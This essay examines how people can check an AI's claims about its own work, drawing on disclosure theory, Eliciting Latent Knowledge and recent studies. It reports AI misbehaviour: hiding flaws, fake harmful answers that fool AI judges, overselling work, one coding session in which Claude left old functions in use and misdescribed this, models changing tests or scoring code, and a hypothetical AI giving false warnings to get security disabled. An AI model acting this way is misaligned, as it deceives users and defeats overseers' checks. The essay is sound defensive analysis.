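In the programming example, suppose half of the programmers never took the test and can't prove that they didn't. Programmers who scored 5 or more still show their results, but those who scored 4 or less hide among the untested. The silent group averages about 4.6, so joining it helps someone with a 4 but not someone with a 5. If only a tenth of the programmers were untested, the average would be about 2.9 and only those with a 1 or a 2 would hide. The more plausible it is that a speaker doesn't know, the more bad news the speaker can conceal.

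Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to some of an AI's reports about its own work. Suppose the user's software records that a coding agent ran a set of tests, and the agent can show the full results. The user knows the results exist, and an agent that wants its work accepted has every reason to show a pass. If the agent doesn't show the results, the user can reasonably treat the tests as failed.

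A search for flaws is much closer to Dye's case, because the user doesn't know what the AI found. An AI that withholds a flaw gives the same clean report as one that missed it, and an AI that missed the flaw can't prove that it was unaware of it.

A search also has a problem that neither theory includes. In the programming example, the people with good news speak first because they can prove it. An AI that wants a program approved could easily demonstrate a flaw, but it usually can't prove that the program has none. An honest AI with a flawless program therefore has no way to distinguish itself from a dishonest one. A user who assumed the worst about every clean report would reject all of them, including the true ones.

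Both theories also assume that speakers know what they want and predict how listeners will interpret their silence. A seller wants a high price, but users are often unsure what an AI is trying to achieve. If an AI omits things out of a habit learned in training, users' suspicion won't make it disclose more.

As AI systems get better at finding flaws, it becomes less plausible that an AI left out a flaw because it missed it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI would deliberately hide a certain flaw, and another source then reveals that the AI didn't report it. The chance that the AI hid the flaw rises to only about 10% if an honest version would have missed it half the time, but to 84% if an honest version would have missed it 1% of the time. So if an AI has found nearly all the flaws planted to test it, a later omission is much more suspicious, provided somebody discovers it.

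Users can also ask for a list of the areas the AI covered, but this is only a weak improvement on a clean report because it doesn't show how well the AI looked. Mythos listed the reuse of network connections among the areas it had covered in May, and curl's September release fixed two flaws in that area that had been present for years. A log of the files the AI opened is more reliable than its own list, but it gives only an upper limit on what the AI could have noticed. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested missed many defects in files they had opened.

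It is more useful to ask the AI for a specific reason why each risky part of the program is safe. For code that copies data into memory, the AI might answer that an earlier line rejects anything longer than 64 bytes. A checker can read that line and test it with 65 bytes. Such an answer partly proves that the code is safe, and if the AI names no such line, the checker knows to examine that code. To hide a flaw there, the AI would have to give a false reason, which the checker might catch.

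## What if a claim cannot be checked, or not in time?

A checker can test a claimed 64-byte limit by sending 65 bytes. Other claims are harder to test because the evidence is missing, the checker knows too little, the test would do damage, or the answer would come too late.

| Obstacle | Example of an AI's claim | What might remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No accessible fact to compare with | "Nobody copied your files," about a server that kept no logs | Keeping logs in future |
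| A checker who knows less than the AI | "This long proof is sound," to someone who isn't a mathematician | An expert, or a proof in smaller steps |
| A dangerous or destructive check | "This airbag will inflate in a crash" | A substitute, such as testing others from the same batch |
| A result that arrives after the decision | "Demand will double next year," to a company signing a lease today | Postponing the decision |
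| An action that nobody can reverse | "Nobody needs this file," before deleting the only copy | A backup |

When an action is irreversible, checking the claim behind it may be easy but come too late. For example, after a file has been permanently deleted, anyone can discover that a colleague needed it.

Some claims cannot be checked because they answer questions with no fixed right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates these questions from those that more information would settle. For example, more information would show whether somebody copied the files, but the right tone for a eulogy is partly a matter of taste.

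A checker who has only the AI's word can do little except accept or reject it. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for commerce between AI agents, includes a test in which nine AI judges assessed defective work using only a claim from whoever had done it. The share each judge approved ranged from 0% to 96.7%. Two Google models tested in the same week approved 43.3% and 96.7%. The strict judges were less willing to accept unsupported claims but no better at detecting defects, so they would also reject good work that came without evidence.

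### A diamond that only seems safe

The hardest case is an AI that has information no available observation would reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal.

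To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so the knowledge is somewhere inside the AI. The problem is getting it out. Developers could add a reporter, a part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those correctly. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has worked out, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the truth.

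Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and describe how each could fail.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Install more cameras and sensors | A more capable AI finds a way to fool them all |
| Have someone tamper with the vault in ways that fool other people, then train the reporter on what really happened | The reporter learns to reason like the most thorough human imaginable, and still misses tampering that no human would understand |
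| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the vault | Teaching people what the predictor knows takes far more computing power than training the predictor did |
| Have people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos | That model contains nothing they can recognise as a diamond |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposal if there is any plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Its argument shows that these methods come without a guarantee, but not that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

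EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that there is no surefire way to learn what a model believes, but researchers have made partial progress. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and others that found patterns in models' internal activity that correlated with the truth. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained three families of models to keep secrets, then found techniques that helped auditors uncover those secrets. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that knowledge was too easy to extract from earlier test models. They have trained models that are more resistant to extraction and that don't report software flaws their overseer would probably miss.

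When researchers plant a secret for an experiment, they can tell whether a technique has worked because they already know the secret. The vault's owner could use the same technique but would have no known answer to check its result against.

### Fake answers that fooled the judges

Safety testers already face a milder version of this problem. They send a model dangerous requests to see whether it will help, and often have another AI judge how harmful the answers are. Nobody can safely test whether the instructions in those answers work.

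In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it, and writing a fake answer that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed. Many models preferred faking to refusing, and the researchers found no clear pattern in which ones did. For example, Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not.

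In a separate experiment, researchers told the models to write fake answers, then showed the answers to eight widely used AI judges. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. A tester who relied on these judges could therefore rate a model as dangerous when its answers were useless. However, the models wrote these fakes on instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do it unprompted.

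Panfilov and colleagues also say that people without expert knowledge can't recognise such fakes, but they give only an example and did not test anyone. The fake answer in their example names two chemicals that don't exist, which a suspicious reader might have discovered by looking them up, much as a maintainer can search a program for an invented function. A fake that used only real names would be much harder for a non-expert to catch.

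The researchers had more success looking inside the models. They trained detectors on the internal activity of models stating simple facts honestly or dishonestly. They needed lies they could recognise with certainty, so they took an existing set of school mathematics problems about harmful topics and told the models to answer deceptively. In larger models, the detectors distinguished deliberately wrong answers from correct ones fairly well. In three models with about 32 billion parameters each, the detectors flagged over 99% of the fake harmful answers and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests.

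This approach tests a lie detector on claims that can be checked, so that it can be used on claims that can't. It works only if a lie about a dangerous request looks much the same inside the model as a lie about arithmetic. The detectors did poorly in small models, and outsiders can't use them on models whose internal workings are private. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on models trained to deny a secret did little better than guessing, so success with one kind of lie may not extend to another.

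### Do models try less when nobody can check?

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that models seem to "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. He also finds that they oversell their work more on such tasks. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks, it wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, Claude presented the old versions as deliberately kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

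This is one experienced user's account of two models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt says his use is untypical, consisting of long autonomous projects near the limit of what the models can do, and that he often can't tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task. He doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred on comparable easy and hard tasks. His impressions could also understate the problem, since he would have missed some failures on the tasks that are hardest to check.

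He suspects that training is the cause. If graders can't judge the quality of an answer, they reward whatever looks good. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checks that are accurate, easy to run and hard to game exist only in areas such as formal proof, running programs and the rules of games. It also uses a simple model to estimate how much quality is lost when a check is poor. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in real quality is that figure multiplied by the correlation between score and quality, so the score overstates the winner's quality more when the correlation is weaker. A correlation of 0.9 gives a gain of 2.3 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.25.

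Measurements in *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) fit parts of Greenblatt's account. The study gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense, which provides an AI service for scientists and employs the researchers. Three AI judges examined each result and flagged overclaiming, the most common fault, in 31.4% of their assessments. They also scored all nine models lower for scientific accuracy than for communication (on average, 6.2 against 7.3 out of 10). But the requests had no reference answers, so the judges faced the same obstacles as any other checker, and the study had no easy-to-check tasks for comparison.

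Overselling is also common where records exist. Yang and colleagues found unsupported claims in 37% of coding agents' reports, though their method was too different to compare this figure with the 31.4%. Automatic scoring doesn't guarantee effort either. NIST, the US standards agency, cites cases in which models raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. Tests can also leave much of a task unchecked. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that many code changes that pass a well-known benchmark's tests would not be good enough for the projects to accept.

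None of this establishes that models try less because a task is hard to check. Researchers could test that by giving a model the same tasks twice, once with a visible automatic test and once without, and having experts grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as difficult for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

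### Why a good record may not carry over

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims. A user can check 900 of them, and all 900 are true. By the arithmetic used earlier for spot-checks, the rate of false claims among similar claims is probably below 0.3%. If that limit also held for the other 100 claims, all of them would probably be true.

But the user can't sample those 100. The AI may be reliable about everything, or only about claims that someone could check. In either case all 900 checkable claims would be true, so checking them doesn't favour either possibility. A user who thought the second had a 20% chance of being true should still think so after 900 successful checks. If such an AI would get 30% of its uncheckable claims wrong, the user should expect about six false claims among the 100. The direct translator and the human simulator pose the same problem, because they give identical answers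 to every question that people can check.

Evidence is mixed on how far honesty carries over from one kind of task to another. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, suggests that a general tendency may link cheating on long coding tasks to overconfident answers about software that doesn't exist. It adds that a developer's priorities could explain both. Panfilov and colleagues found no relationship between how often models faked harmful answers and how often they lied on the MASK benchmark.

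The user can learn more from claims that the AI wrongly believes they can't check. For example, they could ask about events recorded in a log the AI doesn't know about. An AI that gets 30% of apparently uncheckable claims wrong has a 97% chance of making at least one false claim in ten such tests. However, the AI may suspect a test, and this method covers only questions that somebody can already answer. Honesty training has a similar limit, because developers can reward a true answer only if they can recognise it.

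### Checking part of a claim

Suppose an AI tells a company that an old database is safe to delete. The company can't check directly that nobody will ever need it, but it can check parts of the claim. An access log shows whether any program has read the database in the past year, and a lawyer can say whether the company has to keep it.

Debate between AIs applies this idea on a larger scale. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debaters repeatedly breaking down a hard question until they reach a disagreement that a judge with limited abilities can settle. But the paper warns that a judge may confirm the right claim and still adopt an interpretation of the evidence that an AI chose for its own purposes.

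Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts and each check is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 checks are right is only about 82%. Somebody still has to judge whether the parts together support the conclusion. In the database example, the access log and the lawyer's advice don't rule out a future need.

The company can also test a prediction. If nobody needs the database, nobody should complain when the company makes it temporarily unavailable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody needs it, and that such a person would complain within a month 60% of the time. A month without complaints lowers the chance that somebody needs it to (0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4%. The test is useful because the chance of a complaint depends on whether the claim is true. If the AI chooses the prediction, it may pick one that would come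 true either way, for example that the company's website will keep working.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Making the database unavailable also delays its irreversible deletion. Suppose storage costs $500 a month, a wrongful deletion would cost $100,000, and waiting a month gives a 6% chance of discovering that someone needs the database. Spending $500 to wait a month then prevents an expected loss of $6,000. Suppose also that someone who needs the database would complain within a year 95% of the time. If nobody complains in the first month, waiting the other 11 months would cost up to $5,500 and prevent an expected loss of only about $3,700. The company should wait a month, but probably not the whole year.

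Waiting isn't always safe. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, leaving it unpatched for a month may do more harm than a bad patch would. Waiting also reveals only problems that appear before the deadline. A yearly report could easily fail eleven months after the company cut off access.

Results that arrive too late for one decision can still help with the next. A company that has signed a lease based on an AI's forecast can record what happened and see how often such forecasts come true. But by the time it has enough results, it may be using a different model.

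### Acting on a warning without confirming it

If a precaution costs little, people may not need to know whether a warning is true. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L if the warning is true is worth taking when the chance that the warning is true exceeds C/L. For example, if an AI warns that a backup is corrupt, and a new one costs $200 and could prevent a loss of $100,000, the new backup is worth making even if only one such warning in 400 is true.

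It isn't always worth checking a warning before acting on it. Suppose the check costs c and always gives the right answer, the precaution costs C, and the warning has a chance p of being true. Checking first costs c + pC on average, because the user then takes the precaution only if the warning is true. This is cheaper than taking the precaution immediately only when c is less than (1 − p)C. A $400 check isn't worth making before a $200 precaution. But if the precaution is to shut down a service at a cost of $50,000 and the warning has a 10% chance of being true, the same check saves $44,600 on average, provided there is time.

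The vault's owner could use the same reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the reporter says the diamond is gone, people can reject that plan and choose another without understanding how the tampering works. They lose little by doing so if the AI has other good plans. This helps only if the reporter gives the warning, and a human simulator would tell them that the diamond was safe.

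A dishonest AI could also use warnings to get people to do what it wants. If it wanted to disable a security program, it might warn that the program was damaging files and recommend switching it off. Switching off a protection is harmful if the warning is false, even though it may look like a minor precaution. People should therefore choose the precaution themselves and consider how much harm it would do if the AI were lying. An extra backup would do almost none, so the company could make one and leave the security program running while someone investigates.
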